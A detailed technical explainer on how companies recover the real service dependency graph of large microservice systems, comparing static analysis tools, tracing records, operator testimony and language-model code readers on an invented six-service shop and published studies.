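# Recovering the Actual Service Dependency Graph of Large Microservice Systems

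## What a service dependency graph is and what counts as the actual one

A microservice, or service for short, is a small program that a company deploys independently and that other programs call over a network. One team usually owns it. Services call each other by remote procedure call (RPC), in which one service sends a request to another as if it were calling a function in its own code. A service dependency graph represents the whole system, with services as nodes and an edge from A to B when A calls B.

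Companies with hundreds or thousands of services often have no reliable record of their service dependency graph. They rebuild it from source code, records of past requests or network traffic, a process called architecture recovery.

Microservices replaced the monolith, a single program that a company builds and releases as one piece. Gluck (2020), in *Introducing Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture*, explains why Uber, the ride-hailing company, made this change. Around 2012 and 2013, Uber ran mainly on two monoliths. One faulty change could bring the whole business down, releases were slow and risky, and as the staff grew from tens of engineers to hundreds, teams could hardly work independently. Separate services let each team release its own code on its own schedule. Calls between services are slower because they cross a network instead of staying inside one program. Uber willingly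 accepted this, and by 2020 it had about 2,200 critical microservices.

Supporters also expected a gain in clarity. *Microservices* (2014), an early essay describing the style, lists more explicit interfaces as a benefit, because in a monolith only documentation and discipline keep one component out of another's internals, whereas services have to use remote calls. The essay also warns that if the parts do not fit together cleanly, splitting them only moves complexity from the components to the connections between them, a place that is "less explicit and harder to control". The dependency graph is a map of those connections.

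### A small shop and its true graph

The test case from here on is an invented online shop with six services (Web, Checkout, Payments, Fraud, Ledger and Email) connected by five edges.

| Edge | How the call happens |
|---|---|
| Web → Checkout | An ordinary RPC |
| Checkout → Payments | An ordinary RPC |
| Payments → Fraud | An RPC that Payments makes for about 1 request in 2,000 |
| Payments → Ledger | Payments reads Ledger's address from a configuration store while running, and the traffic passes through a load balancer, which spreads it over several copies of Ledger |
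| Checkout → Email | Checkout leaves a message in a queue, and Email picks it up later |

Checkout also contains dead code, which the program can no longer reach. This code refers to a seventh service, Tax, which the shop has retired, so Checkout → Tax is not an edge of the true graph.

The map should include an edge from Checkout to Email, even though Checkout never calls Email directly, because Email does its work on behalf of the customer's order. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, similarly counts work that continues through a queue as part of the request if the request caused it.

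### The graph of the system and the graph of one request

The call graph of a request contains only the services and calls used to handle that request. The shop has one dependency graph, with five edges, but its requests produce at least three different call graphs. An ordinary order uses four of the edges, about one in 2,000 uses all five, and a visitor who looks at a page and leaves may use only Web.

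*ADASCALE* (2026), a paper on allocating machines to services, formalizes this by sorting incoming requests into K classes. Each class k has its own call graph G_k = (V_k, E_k), where V_k is a set of services and E_k a set of calls, and makes up a share π_k(t) of the traffic at time t. The running system is a mixture of these graphs, in proportions that shift from hour to hour. The union of E_1 to E_K gives the edges of the dependency graph, but it omits the shares and which calls occurred together.

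That loss is easy to overlook in a diagram. Jaeger, a widely deployed tool for recording requests as they travel through services, draws a system-wide graph of calls. Jaeger's *Features* cautions that a chain A – B – C in this graph means that some requests involved a call between A and B and some involved a call between B and C. There may be no request that travelled the whole chain, so the graph doesn't show that A depends on C. To show such dependencies, Jaeger offers a second kind of graph, which it builds from complete request paths around one chosen service.

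A large system can have millions of distinct call graphs but a single service dependency graph. In *Complexity at Scale*, Winchester, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed 14 days of call records that the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba released from 2022. They drew an edge wherever one service had called another at least once in that time, and found 64,751 services and 543,948 edges. The same records contained 79.7 million distinct call graphs, nearly 150 for every edge. This count may be low because they treated two requests as identical when they involved the same pairs of services, regardless of the order or number of calls. It may also be inflated, since an earlier audit found a great deal of data missing from these records, and gaps can make identical requests look different. Winchester and colleagues argue that the gaps are systematic and so do not inflate the variety, but they left the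 full analysis out of the paper for lack of space.

Sources also use these terms differently. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) distinguishes "topology" from "request workflows", which matches the distinction drawn here. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) seems to give each customer-facing function its own dependency graph, and it reports an average of more than 45 call graphs per dependency graph in Alibaba's data. *Unveiling Graph Structures in Microservices*, a blog article with formal definitions, uses "call graph" for a map of the whole system that labels every edge with an operation name. Comparing figures across sources therefore requires checking what each one counted.

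### Four kinds of edge

Even with the system-wide graph alone in view, engineers mean different things by an edge.

**Declared edges** are the calls that somebody listed in a document, diagram or configuration file, and they may be wrong. Such lists are dependable for software packages because the build tool reads them and fails if they are wrong. Services have no equivalent by default. *Visually Analyzing Company-wide Software Service Dependencies* (2023) points out that a dependency on another service may exist only as one HTTP request somewhere in the source code. *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies*, by engineers at Google, describes developers listing in their design documents the services they propose to call, and adds that this information quickly goes stale as services change.

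**Possible edges** are the calls that the code could make, given some input and the configuration it runs with. Payments → Fraud is possible even in weeks when no order triggers a check. Checkout → Tax is not possible, although a search of the code for service names will find it. The definition includes configuration because the code alone does not determine which calls are possible. The Google engineers note that identical programs can have very different dependencies in different environments, and that code inside a program is a poor predictor of whether the program depends on another service. Code can also lack the address of a service it calls, as Payments' code does for Ledger.

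**Observed edges** are the calls seen during a particular period. Suppose each payment independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fraud check. The probability of seeing no check in n payments is then (1,999/2,000)^n. After 1,000 payments it is about 61%, so even a map drawn from a record of every call would probably lack Fraud. After 10,000 payments it is under 1%.

Rarely used edges like the shop's are common in practice. In the Alibaba records, 21% of services received fewer than ten calls in two weeks, while the busiest 1% received 87% of all calls. The length of the observation window also affects the results. The service with the 26th largest number of callers over the two weeks ranked 4,809th when Winchester and colleagues counted callers in each minute and averaged the counts. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) reports recovering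 the graph of a 20-service test system from three minutes of network activity, but with load driven evenly through the system. The paper acknowledges that real graphs have long tails of calls that occur rarely or only under specific conditions, and that it has no evidence of how its tool performs on such graphs.

**Fail-close edges** are calls whose failure makes the caller fail too. On a fail-open edge, the caller carries on without the answer. If Email is down, Checkout's message waits in the queue and the order goes through, so that edge is fail-open. Payments → Fraud is fail-close if Payments refuses every order it cannot check, and fail-open if it lets those orders pass. A few lines of error handling determine which it is, and the map of calls looks the same either way. In *Uber's Failover Architecture*, Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues (2026) report that some of Uber's unsafe dependencies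 were accidental and that others came from a general habit of passing any failure on to the caller. Their tools found 4,155 fail-close dependencies on services that Uber wanted to be able to switch off in an emergency.

"The actual graph" can therefore mean the possible edges, the observed edges or the fail-close edges, and all three meanings are in legitimate use. Accurately observed edges and fail-close edges are always possible edges, but a fail-close edge may not be among the observed ones, because a call can be both rare and indispensable. Of the two main kinds of evidence, source code describes which paths are possible but cannot establish which path a particular request took, as Dang and colleagues put it. Records of requests show the paths taken but cannot establish every path that is possible. For the shop, "true graph" will mean the five edges in the table, which are the possible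 edges under its present configuration and also the edges a perfect observer would eventually see.

### Scoring a recovered graph

To say how good a reconstruction is, researchers compare it with a ground truth, a graph that they have established by other means. Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications*, use the three standard measures. Applied to edges, these are:

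- Precision = correct edges / (correct edges + false edges), the share of reported edges that are real.
- Recall = correct edges / (correct edges + missed edges), the share of real edges that the reconstruction reports.
- F1 = 2 × correct edges / (2 × correct edges + false edges + missed edges), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Suppose an engineer at the shop draws the map from memory as Web → Checkout, Checkout → Payments, Payments → Ledger and Checkout → Tax. Three edges are correct, one is false, and the edges to Fraud and Email are missing. Precision is 3/4, or 0.75, recall is 3/5, or 0.60, and F1 is 6/9, or about 0.67. If the ground truth is instead the calls made during one quiet hour with no fraud checks, only the edge to Email is missing, and recall and F1 both rise to 0.75. The same drawing gets different scores, so a score means little unless the reader knows which graph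 was used as ground truth.

F1 also gives a false edge the same weight as a missed one, though few users of the map would. Computing it requires a correct graph to compare against. Schneider and colleagues had manually built models of 17 open-source applications with 5 to 17 components each. Winchester and colleagues describe access to ground-truth data for large industrial systems as scarce, so the reconstructions that companies rely on most are the hardest to score.

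### Who needs the graph, and which one

Engineers responding to an outage need to know the path of the failing requests and which calls are fail-close. Gluck writes that engineers at Uber had to work through around 50 services belonging to 12 teams to find the root cause of a problem. Dang and colleagues write that when the record of a request is missing an edge, responders piece together the missing part from logs, metrics and source code during the incident.

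Maintenance requires knowing the possible edges. A team that wants to switch off Fraud must find every service that might call it, and traffic from a quiet day could include no such calls. Such decisions come up often. Uber calculated that half of its microservices turned over every 1.5 years, and each replacement could force the teams that called the old service to change their own code. *The Microservice Dependency Matrix* (2023) presents a method for this kind of work that extracts dependencies from source code so that developers can track how they change between versions. It leaves asynchronous calls, such as Checkout → Email, to later research.

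Planners who decide how many machines each service gets need request counts on the graph's edges. A million payments send a million requests to Ledger and about 500 to Fraud, but the two edges look the same without counts. Dang and colleagues add that planners must also know which upstream service the demand comes from, and a broken record of the calls can attribute it to the wrong service.

Security staff need the graph to work out how far an intruder could get. The Google engineers observe that when an attacker compromises one system, the systems that depend on it may also be at risk. A map of observed calls is too small for this purpose, because an attacker need not follow the routes that customers use. The engineers also want the graph for restarting a company's systems after a disaster, because two services that depend on each other cannot start from nothing. They want it for setting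 reliability targets too, since no service can be more reliable than the services it critically depends on.

The people who build microservice systems write every service and choose the boundaries between them, yet they often still have to reconstruct which service calls which. What, then, does building a system from parts guarantee about whether anyone can see what the parts do and how they combine? The same question applies to AI systems, for which some people now propose this design.

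## The "death star" diagrams and what operators say they cannot list

One well-known piece of evidence on that question is the death star diagram, which engineers named after the spherical battle station in the *Star Wars* films. It shows each service as a point on a circle, with a line between any two that interact. For a large company, the lines merge into a dark disc. Examples circulate under the names of Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and Uber, and some are much easier to trace to a source than others.

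### Where the diagrams came from

Uber's diagram has the clearest origin. Gluck's 2020 article includes it with a caption that dates it to about mid-2018 and cites Jaeger as the source. Jaeger, which Uber built and later released as open source, records real requests, so the diagram's lines are observed edges. The caption doesn't give the observation period or the fraction of requests recorded.

In *An Open-Source Benchmark Suite for Cloud and IoT Microservices* (2019), Gan and 23 colleagues introduced DeathStarBench, a set of microservice applications for research experiments. They explain the name in a footnote and print the dependency graphs of three cloud providers, including Netflix and Twitter, noting that such dependencies are hard to describe and change often. They cite as sources a talk from Twitter and two slide decks by Adrian Cockcroft, who helped lead Netflix's move to the public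 cloud and then joined the investment firm Battery Ventures. These references show who presented the diagrams, but not when Netflix or Twitter drew them or from what data.

Other slides by Cockcroft narrow the possibilities a little. His London talk *Migrating to Microservices* (2014) listed tools for seeing the traffic between services. AppDynamics, a commercial product, tagged every request and drew the resulting flows. Boundary, another product, watched packets crossing the network and added them up. Netflix had also built request identifiers into its own software libraries, which Cockcroft said scaled further than centralized commercial tools. All of these methods record a running system. Netflix probably used one or more of them for its famous diagram, though this is unproven. If so, the lines are observed edges, like Uber's.

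Cockcroft also drew graphs of systems that did not exist. Cockcroft (2016) demonstrated a simulator in *Evolution of Microservices*, a talk with the same title as one of the decks that Gan and colleagues cite. The simulator reads a file listing groups of services and their dependencies, imitates the traffic between them, and produces a graph for display. A dense diagram without a stated method could therefore show declared or imaginary edges.

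Amazon's diagram is the hardest to trace. In an undated forum thread, *Undoing the Amazon Death Star link?*, a poster asks for a developer's story about how Amazon untangled its software in the mid-2000s. The poster recalls the developer calling the code base a "Death Star", so the name may have had nothing to do with a diagram. The thread links to a Twitter post by Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer. Twitter encodes the posting time in each post's ID, which dates this one to 11 June 2016. A later reply mentions "that 2008 microservice Tweet". If the writer meant the same post, 2008 must be the date of whatever Vogels was showing. It has not been established who at Amazon drew the diagram or what records they used.

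It is also unknown who coined the nickname. It does not appear in the text of Cockcroft's 2014 slides. It was in use by February 2018, when *Architecture at different levels of abstraction* (2018), a blog post, described searching for a half-remembered picture and finding it under the label "Netflix Death Star Architecture". In May 2019, The Morning Paper's *An open-source benchmark suite for microservices and their hardware-software implications* (2019), a blog post summarizing the work of Gan and colleagues, treated such diagrams as a well-known product of microservices.

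### What a dense diagram can tell a reader

A dependency graph can be sparse and still blacken a circular diagram. In the Alibaba records that Winchester and colleagues analysed, a service called about 8.4 others on average. If Uber's 2,200 critical services each called that many, the diagram would have about 18,500 lines. On a circle 20 centimetres across, neighbouring points would be less than 0.3 millimetres apart, and lines 0.1 millimetres thick, drawn between random points, would have enough ink to cover the disc seven times. Yet those lines would join fewer than 0.4% of the possible pairs of caller and called service. Most of the blackness comes from the number of services and the circular layout.

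The same layout hides mistakes. If Uber's records had missed its own equivalent of Payments → Fraud, nobody would notice one missing line among 18,500. To check whether the map is right, someone would have to compare it with a better one, and nobody has published such a comparison for any of the four diagrams.

A death star diagram doesn't necessarily mean that a company is ignorant of its service dependencies. Uber, for example, had a system that recorded calls and could draw them. But people could not use the drawing to follow one failing request or to tell which calls were fail-close. In 2026, eight years after the date of the diagram, Uber was still using special tools to find its fail-close dependencies.

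Monoliths can be densely connected too. In his 2014 slides, Cockcroft suggested that engineers who wanted to understand the boundaries in their existing code should use Structure 101, a program for analysing code structure, and should buy a bigger printer and wallpaper a room. A monolith's connections lie inside one program, so network tools cannot show them. The 2018 blogger described a training session in which almost everyone condemned the dependency map of a "big ball of mud", a program without clear structure, and was struck that architects seemed not to judge Netflix's diagram the same way.

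### What engineers say about their own systems

Engineers' statements are more direct evidence of what companies can list. The fullest account comes from Uber. Besides the search through 50 services and 12 teams for one root cause, Gluck describes services as black boxes whose behaviour can change at any time. Gluck says calls run many layers deep, so a slowdown far down the chain causes problems at the top. Around 2018, one simple integration involved ten different points in the system. Ownership had also become unclear, as teams wrote code inside each other's services, changed each other's data models, and sometimes released new versions on the owners' behalf.

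Only part of Gluck's account is about a missing list. Even with a perfect map of which 50 services lay on the path, the engineers would still have had to examine them and talk to 12 teams. Gluck also writes that seeing what is really happening is impossible "without the right tools", which concedes that the right tools make some of it visible. His account is good evidence that a large graph is hard to use, but weaker evidence that Uber lacked one.

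Gergely Orosz, who managed engineers on Uber's payments platform, explains how a company can lose track of its services. In posts collected in *One Team at Uber is Moving from Microservices to Macroservices*, on the website High Scalability, he put the total at around 4,000 and rising. That is well above Gluck's 2,200 "critical" services, so even the number of nodes depends on who is counting and for what purpose. In the early days, Orosz recalls, anyone could create a service at any time to do one small thing, and a single person often built and maintained it. Uber had hundreds of teams, 95% of which he did not know, and each could follow or ignore the company's guidelines. He counts this freedom as a benefit because it let people move fast and experiment, but it also meant that nobody could keep a central list by hand.

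Netflix engineers Vinay Chella, Ioannis Papapanagiotou and Kunal Kundaje made a narrower admission, according to The Register's *What do microservices do to data stores?* (2016). They wrote that, with thousands of microservices running, they were "not always aware" of the traffic these might generate on the company's backend systems. This concerns traffic volume: an engineer can know that Payments calls Ledger without knowing whether it does so a thousand or a million times a day. The Register's headline turned the remark into the claim that Netflix "had no idea!"

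*Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies*, published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2017 or later, makes the broadest claim. Drawing on their work at Google, its authors doubt that employees of a company with more than 100 microservices could draw an accurate dependency diagram, or guarantee that a new dependency would not create a cycle, in which services end up depending on each other. Many companies are past that size. The authors cite more than 150 microservices in just one part of the Financial Times's systems, and thousands at Google, Netflix and Twitter, a scale they think puts the task "beyond human capabilities".

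This is a judgement, and the article reports no test of it. The standard is also strict. If a company has 100 services that each call three others, its diagram has 300 edges. If its engineers remember each edge correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole diagram right is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The company would fail to meet this standard nearly every time, even though its engineers' maps would contain about 99% of the edges. The standard suits restarting everything after a disaster, when one forgotten edge can matter a great deal. A map with 99% of the edges would usually be good enough for planning how many machines each service needs.

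The authors describe what happens when engineers overlook a dependency. In one incident, the failure of a source-control system, which stores a company's code, also took down the server that held the documentation, so nobody could read the repair instructions until the system was repaired. The authors also quote the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's 1987 definition of a distributed system as one in which the failure of a computer you had never heard of can make your own unusable.

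Seshagiri, Huye and colleagues interviewed twelve people from industry for a 2022 study, which the DOCC Lab, a research group at Tufts University, summarizes on its website. They wanted to know whether seven open-source test systems used in academic experiments resemble real deployments. The participants described systems with hundreds to thousands of services and a mix of communication methods. The researchers were surprised that some deployments contained cycles and that it was unclear whether the services formed a hierarchy.

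These answers support the ACM article on one point, its concern that companies end up with cycles. The uncertainty over hierarchies may mean that participants lacked a reliable graph to check, or that they understood "hierarchy" differently. The study recorded what twelve people believed about their systems and did not measure the systems.

### Selection, motive and the missing error rate

This testimony is hard to dismiss because it all comes from people who worked on the systems or spoke with those who did, and the complaints recur at companies that have little in common beyond their size. But companies and engineers choose what to publish, and often they are introducing a remedy. Gluck wrote to present Uber's method of grouping services into domains. The Netflix engineers' remark accompanied a new open-source tool for testing databases under load, and the ACM article leads up to a way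 of controlling dependencies. These writers all had reason to describe the original problem vividly, although it is equally possible that they built the remedies because the problem was bad.

Operators' accounts also get distorted when others retell them. Orosz first wrote on Twitter that "we're moving" many of Uber's microservices to larger services, and readers took this to mean that Uber was abandoning microservices. He then clarified that he was speaking for his own team, that most of the small services would stay as they were, and that the total would keep growing. He also thought that a monolith with thousands of developers would have comparable problems. High Scalability quotes critics of microservices alongside a happier user at the chemicals and drugs company Bayer, for whom maintaining a large monolith had been "a nightmare" and microservices were much better, but neither side offered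 measurements.

The most serious gap is that none of these operators gives the precision or recall of a map that engineers drew from memory, as one can for the invented shop. An experiment could measure both by asking the engineers who own a set of services to list the calls those services make, then comparing the lists with the best available record from source code and traffic. Until somebody publishes one, the testimony supports the claim that people at large companies cannot list all the calls from memory. It doesn't show whether they would miss 2% or 40% of them, or how much better they would do with the tools they already have.

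### Companies that do keep a list

Operators with reliable maps would have less reason to write about the subject, so silence proves little. Some do have machine-made maps, and Netflix described one in 2026. The ACM article describes the closest thing to an authoritative list. At Google, each program can carry a list of the remote calls its owners expect it to make, and the software that makes those calls reports any that are not on the list. A design document has no such check, so a program can start making a new call without anyone noticing that the document omits it.

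Even so, *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies* does not claim that Google's lists form a complete graph. Most owners blocked unlisted calls only in test systems. In production, the software let them through and raised an alert. An alert reveals a missing entry only once the call occurs, and an entry for a call the program no longer makes can stay in the list without triggering anything. The lists are thus better protected against missing edges than against false ones.

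At Meta, researchers counted more than 18,500 services running as 12 million instances. The DOCC Lab adds that some of Meta's software did not fit neatly into the notion of a service, and that many request traces had parts that nobody could recover.

Google's engineers considered filling the lists automatically from past traffic, but rare calls were a problem. Some calls happen only when a program is crashing or shutting down, so they may never appear in the history, and owners have to add them by hand. However, the code that makes such a call can be read before the call ever happens.

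## Reading the graph from source code

Static analysis aims to recover the possible edges by reading source code and configuration without running the system. It can find rare calls such as Payments → Fraud, and a company can repeat it after every code change.

### From files to edges

A static tool first needs a list of the services. Most systems come with deployment files, such as those for Docker Compose or Kubernetes, which list the programs to start. *ModARO* (Manglaras, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made of small modules called extractors, each of which reads one technology and adds its findings to a shared model. If a project has no Docker Compose files, its developers can swap in an extractor that looks for Java build files, and the modules that search for calls will still work.

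The tool then lists each service's endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts particular requests. Programmers who use Spring, a popular Java framework, mark an endpoint with an annotation such as `@PostMapping("/charge")` above the code that handles the request. A text search can find these annotations.

Outgoing calls take more work. In Spring, they often go through an object called a RestTemplate. *A Feature Dataset of Microservices-based Systems* (2024) describes a procedure that finds every such object in a class (a unit of Java code), collects the calls made through it and extracts each call's address. The address may be an expression such as `base + "/charge"`. The procedure replaces each variable and function in the expression with its content until only plain text remains. If Checkout's code sets `base` to `http://payments`, the result is `http://payments/charge`.

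The tool still has to work out which program the name "payments" in that address refers to. Many systems use service discovery, in which each service registers its name with a central registry when it starts, and callers look the name up there. A static tool has no live registry to consult, but it can usually read the names in the services' configuration files.

Finally, the tool matches callers to endpoints. The name "payments" identifies the service and the path "/charge" identifies the endpoint, so the tool draws an edge from Checkout to Payments.

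### How edges go missing and false ones get in

Each of these steps can fail. The step that turns expressions into text fails on **addresses built at run time**. The procedure in *A Feature Dataset of Microservices-based Systems* looks only inside one class, so it can go wrong when an address uses a constant or function defined elsewhere. A more thorough program could follow those references, but it still could not resolve Payments → Ledger, because Ledger's address is not in the code. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) lists network calls among the weak points of static analysis, along with reflection, in which a running program picks the code to execute by name. It fills the gaps with records of real requests.

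**Message topics** connect services without a web address or endpoint. Checkout sends a message to a topic such as "orders", and Email subscribes to that topic. To find the edge, a tool must recognize the library calls that send and receive messages, work out the topic's name on both sides and match the names. The name often comes from configuration too.

A system written in **several languages** takes more work to analyze, because each language and framework has its own way of writing an endpoint or a call. According to *Network Centrality as a New Perspective on Microservice Architecture* (2025), Code2DFD is one of the most effective tools but handles only Java projects that use Spring Boot. If Fraud were written in Python, such a tool would miss every call Fraud makes. One alternative is to translate all languages into a common representation, which requires a new translator for each language.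 Manglaras and colleagues prefer pattern searches, which are quicker to write but less exact.

Many companies keep each service's code in a **separate repository**, so the checkout service's repository shows the call but not the endpoint that answers it. A company could copy all the code to one place, but then a small change to one service would mean analysing the whole system again. In a companion paper, *Distributed Architecture Reconstruction of Polyglot and Multi-Repository Microservice Projects* (2026), the same group proposes that each repository produce its own partial model whenever the team builds the service. Calls to other services stay as unresolved links until a later step merges the models and matches up the links. The group configured ModARO for ten open-source projects and found no file it could not read. Eight practitioners found it more useful and easier to use than an earlier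 tool.

**Dead code** produces false edges such as Checkout → Tax, because a text search also finds calls that the program never runs. The tool could drop every call that matches no running service, but that would also drop real calls whose targets it failed to identify.

A typical static tool would therefore report four edges for the shop: Web → Checkout, Checkout → Payments, Payments → Fraud and the false Checkout → Tax. It would miss the edges to Ledger and Email. Its precision of 75%, recall of 60% and F1 of 0.67 are the same as those of the map the engineer drew from memory, which included the edge to Ledger but not the one to Fraud. Combining the two maps gives four of the five real edges and one false one, which raises recall to 80% and F1 to 0.80.

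### Thirteen tools and seventeen applications

The best evidence on how real tools perform is the comparison that Schneider and colleagues completed in December 2024. To find tools, they repeated an earlier literature review for newer publications in four academic databases, which gave 144 results. They also searched Google, X, Reddit and Medium, which gave another 315 results. Most of these were requests for advice and how-to guides, and only one led to a tool that fitted the study, a commercial product called ContextMap. Including those from the earlier review, they had 13 tools in total.

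The comparison left out four of these tools. Prophet2 would not compile, and its main developers had left academia. The static part of microTOM duplicated that of another tool, microMiner. The researchers could run only part of authz-flow-analysis, and no other tool shared its special purpose of finding which operations read or change data. protoc-gen-scip handles only calls made through a dedicated RPC protocol, whereas all the test applications used REST, which relies on ordinary web requests. The results therefore don't cover systems built on such protocols, where calls may be easier to trace because both sides usually share a formal description of the interface.

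Some of the other nine tools had problems. Attack Graph Generator crashed, but only after finishing the part the researchers needed. MicroMiner needed small repairs and help from its developers. MicroGraal reproduced its published result on one well-known application but returned nothing for any of the test applications.

The 17 test applications were all written in Java, mostly with Spring. Together, their hand-made diagrams contain 182 components (services, databases and outside parties) and 385 connections. One researcher searched the code for endpoints and added 63 that the diagrams lacked, and a second checked the additions. Two researchers then independently compared each tool's output with the diagrams, and a third settled disagreements.

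| Tool | Correct connections | False connections | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, components | F1, endpoints | F1, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2DFD | 320 of 385 | 27 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| MicroDepGraph | 124 of 245 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.87 | – | 0.74 |
| Attack Graph Generator | 279 of 324 | 432 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.80 | – | 0.60 |
| RAD-source | 7 of 385 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | 0.67 | 0.29 |
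| Prophet | 4 of 385 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.08 |
| RAD | 0 of 259 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| ContextMap | 0 of 206 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| MicroGraal | 0 of 173 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| microMiner | – | – | – | – | – | 0.71 | – | 0.71 |

*Precision, recall and the first F1 column refer to connections. A dash means that the tool does not attempt the task or that the measure is undefined.*

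Five of the eight tools that should find connections found seven or fewer. All of them appeared to run successfully, so a user without a correct diagram for comparison might have mistaken an almost empty diagram for an accurate one.

The totals in the second column differ because some tools could not analyse every application, and the study calculated each tool's recall only over the applications that tool could analyse. If the connections in the other applications count as missed, MicroDepGraph's recall falls from 0.51 to 0.32 and Attack Graph Generator's from 0.86 to 0.72. Attack Graph Generator also reported more false connections than real ones. It reads only deployment files, which show what runs together but often not which service calls which, and this probably explains much of the error.

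Code2DFD is the only tool that did well on both precision and recall. Two of the study's authors wrote it, and some of the authors also worked on the ground-truth diagrams, so the tool and the diagrams may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as a connection. The study disclosed the overlap with the dataset, and reviewers had approved its method in advance.

False positives came mainly from crude rules of thumb and programming mistakes. Prophet, for example, treats every top-level folder as a service. Missed results often came from relying on deployment files, which left out 65 components. Schneider and colleagues examined everything the tools missed and found that existing techniques could in principle detect all of it. They think a more careful version of Code2DFD, with some methods borrowed from RAD and RAD-source, could score very highly on these applications.

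Combining tools helped, but the trade-off between precision and recall depended on the rule for combining them. Accepting every connection reported by either Code2DFD or Attack Graph Generator raised recall to 0.97 but lowered precision to 0.48. (The study reports 412 false connections for this pair, which cannot be right if Attack Graph Generator alone produced 432, but precision is close to one half on either count.) Requiring the two tools to agree, wherever both had produced results, left no false connections and gave a recall of 0.72. The best F1 for connections, 0.89, came from accepting anything that Code2DFD or MicroDepGraph reported, slightly above Code2DFD's 0.87. For components, connections and endpoints together, a combination of four tools reached 0.91, against 0.86 for Code2DFD.

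A team about to switch off a service might well choose the combination with 0.97 recall, since checking a false caller takes minutes and overlooking a real one can cause an outage. An automatic check that blocks a release whenever it finds a forbidden call needs precision more than recall, because developers soon learn to ignore a check that raises false alarms.

The ground truth itself came from reading code, so it may include connections that never occur in practice. Cao, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *CATMA*, compared four diagrams from the same collection with models built from records of the running applications' web traffic. They found 54 components or connections only in the diagrams and six only in the traffic. One of those six was a user's connection to an application's service registry, through which the user fetched the registry's web page and stylesheet.

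The 54 are not all dead code. Some may be calls that nobody triggered during the test, and others may have used a protocol the recorder didn't capture. Misconfiguration is another common cause, since callers can fail to find a service with the wrong settings even when their code is correct. The comparison alone cannot separate these cases.

### From 17 components to tens of thousands

The largest of the 17 applications has 17 components and 42 connections, while Uber has 2,200 critical services and the Alibaba records contain nearly 544,000 edges. If Code2DFD made errors at the same rate on a graph the size of Alibaba's, it would miss about 92,000 edges and report about 38,000 false ones.

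That is an extrapolation, and the true rates could be better or worse. Large companies are more likely to use several languages, separate repositories and configuration stores, all of which make static recovery harder. But a company can also require all its teams to make calls through one library, which would make its calls easier to find than those in 17 unrelated projects. Schneider and colleagues warn that the tools could perform differently on larger or more complex systems, and they know of no bigger dataset to test them on. Uber uses static checks on its own code, but for the narrower task of finding fail-close calls.

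### When analysers disagree about one program

To remove the false edge to Tax, a tool has to establish that no path through Checkout's code leads to the call. This requires a call graph, a map of which functions inside the program call which others. Most of the tools in the comparison rely on searches for names and annotations instead. More thorough analysis would normally use a general framework for building call graphs, and several exist for Java.

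Zhong, Wold and Windmann (2026), in *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth*, ran four of them, named Soot, SootUp, WALA and Doop, on a collection of more than 125 small test programs. They had no correct answers to score against, so they measured agreement with the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Agreement between two graphs is the number of edges that both contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. Soot and WALA agreed on only about 10% to 21% of edges, depending on the settings. Soot and SootUp, which share an origin, agreed on about 32%. Using the same algorithm in two frameworks didn't help much. Soot and WALA still agreed on only 21% when both used rapid type analysis.

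The researchers traced about 45% of the disagreements to static initialization, the code that Java runs when it first loads a class. They traced about 30% to lambdas (small unnamed functions passed around as data) and similar features, and about 15% to reflection. In one example, a program wraps a call in a lambda and then runs the lambda. WALA followed the call, but Soot with its default settings treated the code behind the lambda as unreachable. If that code called Fraud, an analyst using Soot would delete a real edge as dead code.

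The percentages overstate the problem for service graphs. Agreement with Doop was close to zero, but mostly because Doop includes Java's internal code and so produced about 15,000 edges where Soot produced about 150. Even if Doop had found all of Soot's edges, the index would be about 0.01. Differences over initialization code would not change the service graph either, unless that code made a remote call. The test programs also deliberately isolate difficult language features, so ordinary business code might produce better agreement. Still, the study shows that two respected tools can give different results about which code is reachable, without any error message.

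More detailed analysis did not solve the problem. In theory, a more precise setting should only remove false edges, but in WALA a setting meant to increase precision added many new ones because it turned on guesses about reflection. Doop's most demanding analysis ran out of resources even on these small programs.

### Language models as readers of code

A language model can follow a naming convention that no one wrote a rule for, so it might recover edges that fixed rules miss. There are few measurements so far, and they concern related tasks more than the service graph itself.

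Sapunov (2026), in *Theory of Code Space*, asked six models to map the dependencies in computer-generated programs, whose true graphs were known. Each program had 27 to 30 modules (files of code) and 70 to 84 dependencies. Each model could take 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a name, and had to write down its current map after every three actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did best, with an F1 of 0.68 (precision 0.78, recall 0.60), and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed with 0.66. The best rule-based method scored 0.58. The other four models scored lower than that, with the weakest at 0.15.

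The kinds of edges they found matter more for services. Some connections in the programs exist only because a configuration file lists them, similar to a service address kept in configuration. The two leading models found all of these, but so did the simple rule-based method that opened configuration files first. No model found more than 18% of the calls between modules at run time, and the rule-based methods found none.

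Some of these low scores come from the test's design. The models had only 20 actions, too few to open every file, and an edge counted as wrong if its file path or type did not match exactly. Sapunov calls the results preliminary because each model was run only once, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

*Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) reports a much higher figure. In a small manual check of a tool that uses a language model to trace calls between functions, the model identified every dependency correctly for 93.22% of functions. The paper attributes this partly to the called functions being either in the same file or named in that file's import statements. Remote calls lack this advantage because the code they reach is in another program, often in another repository.

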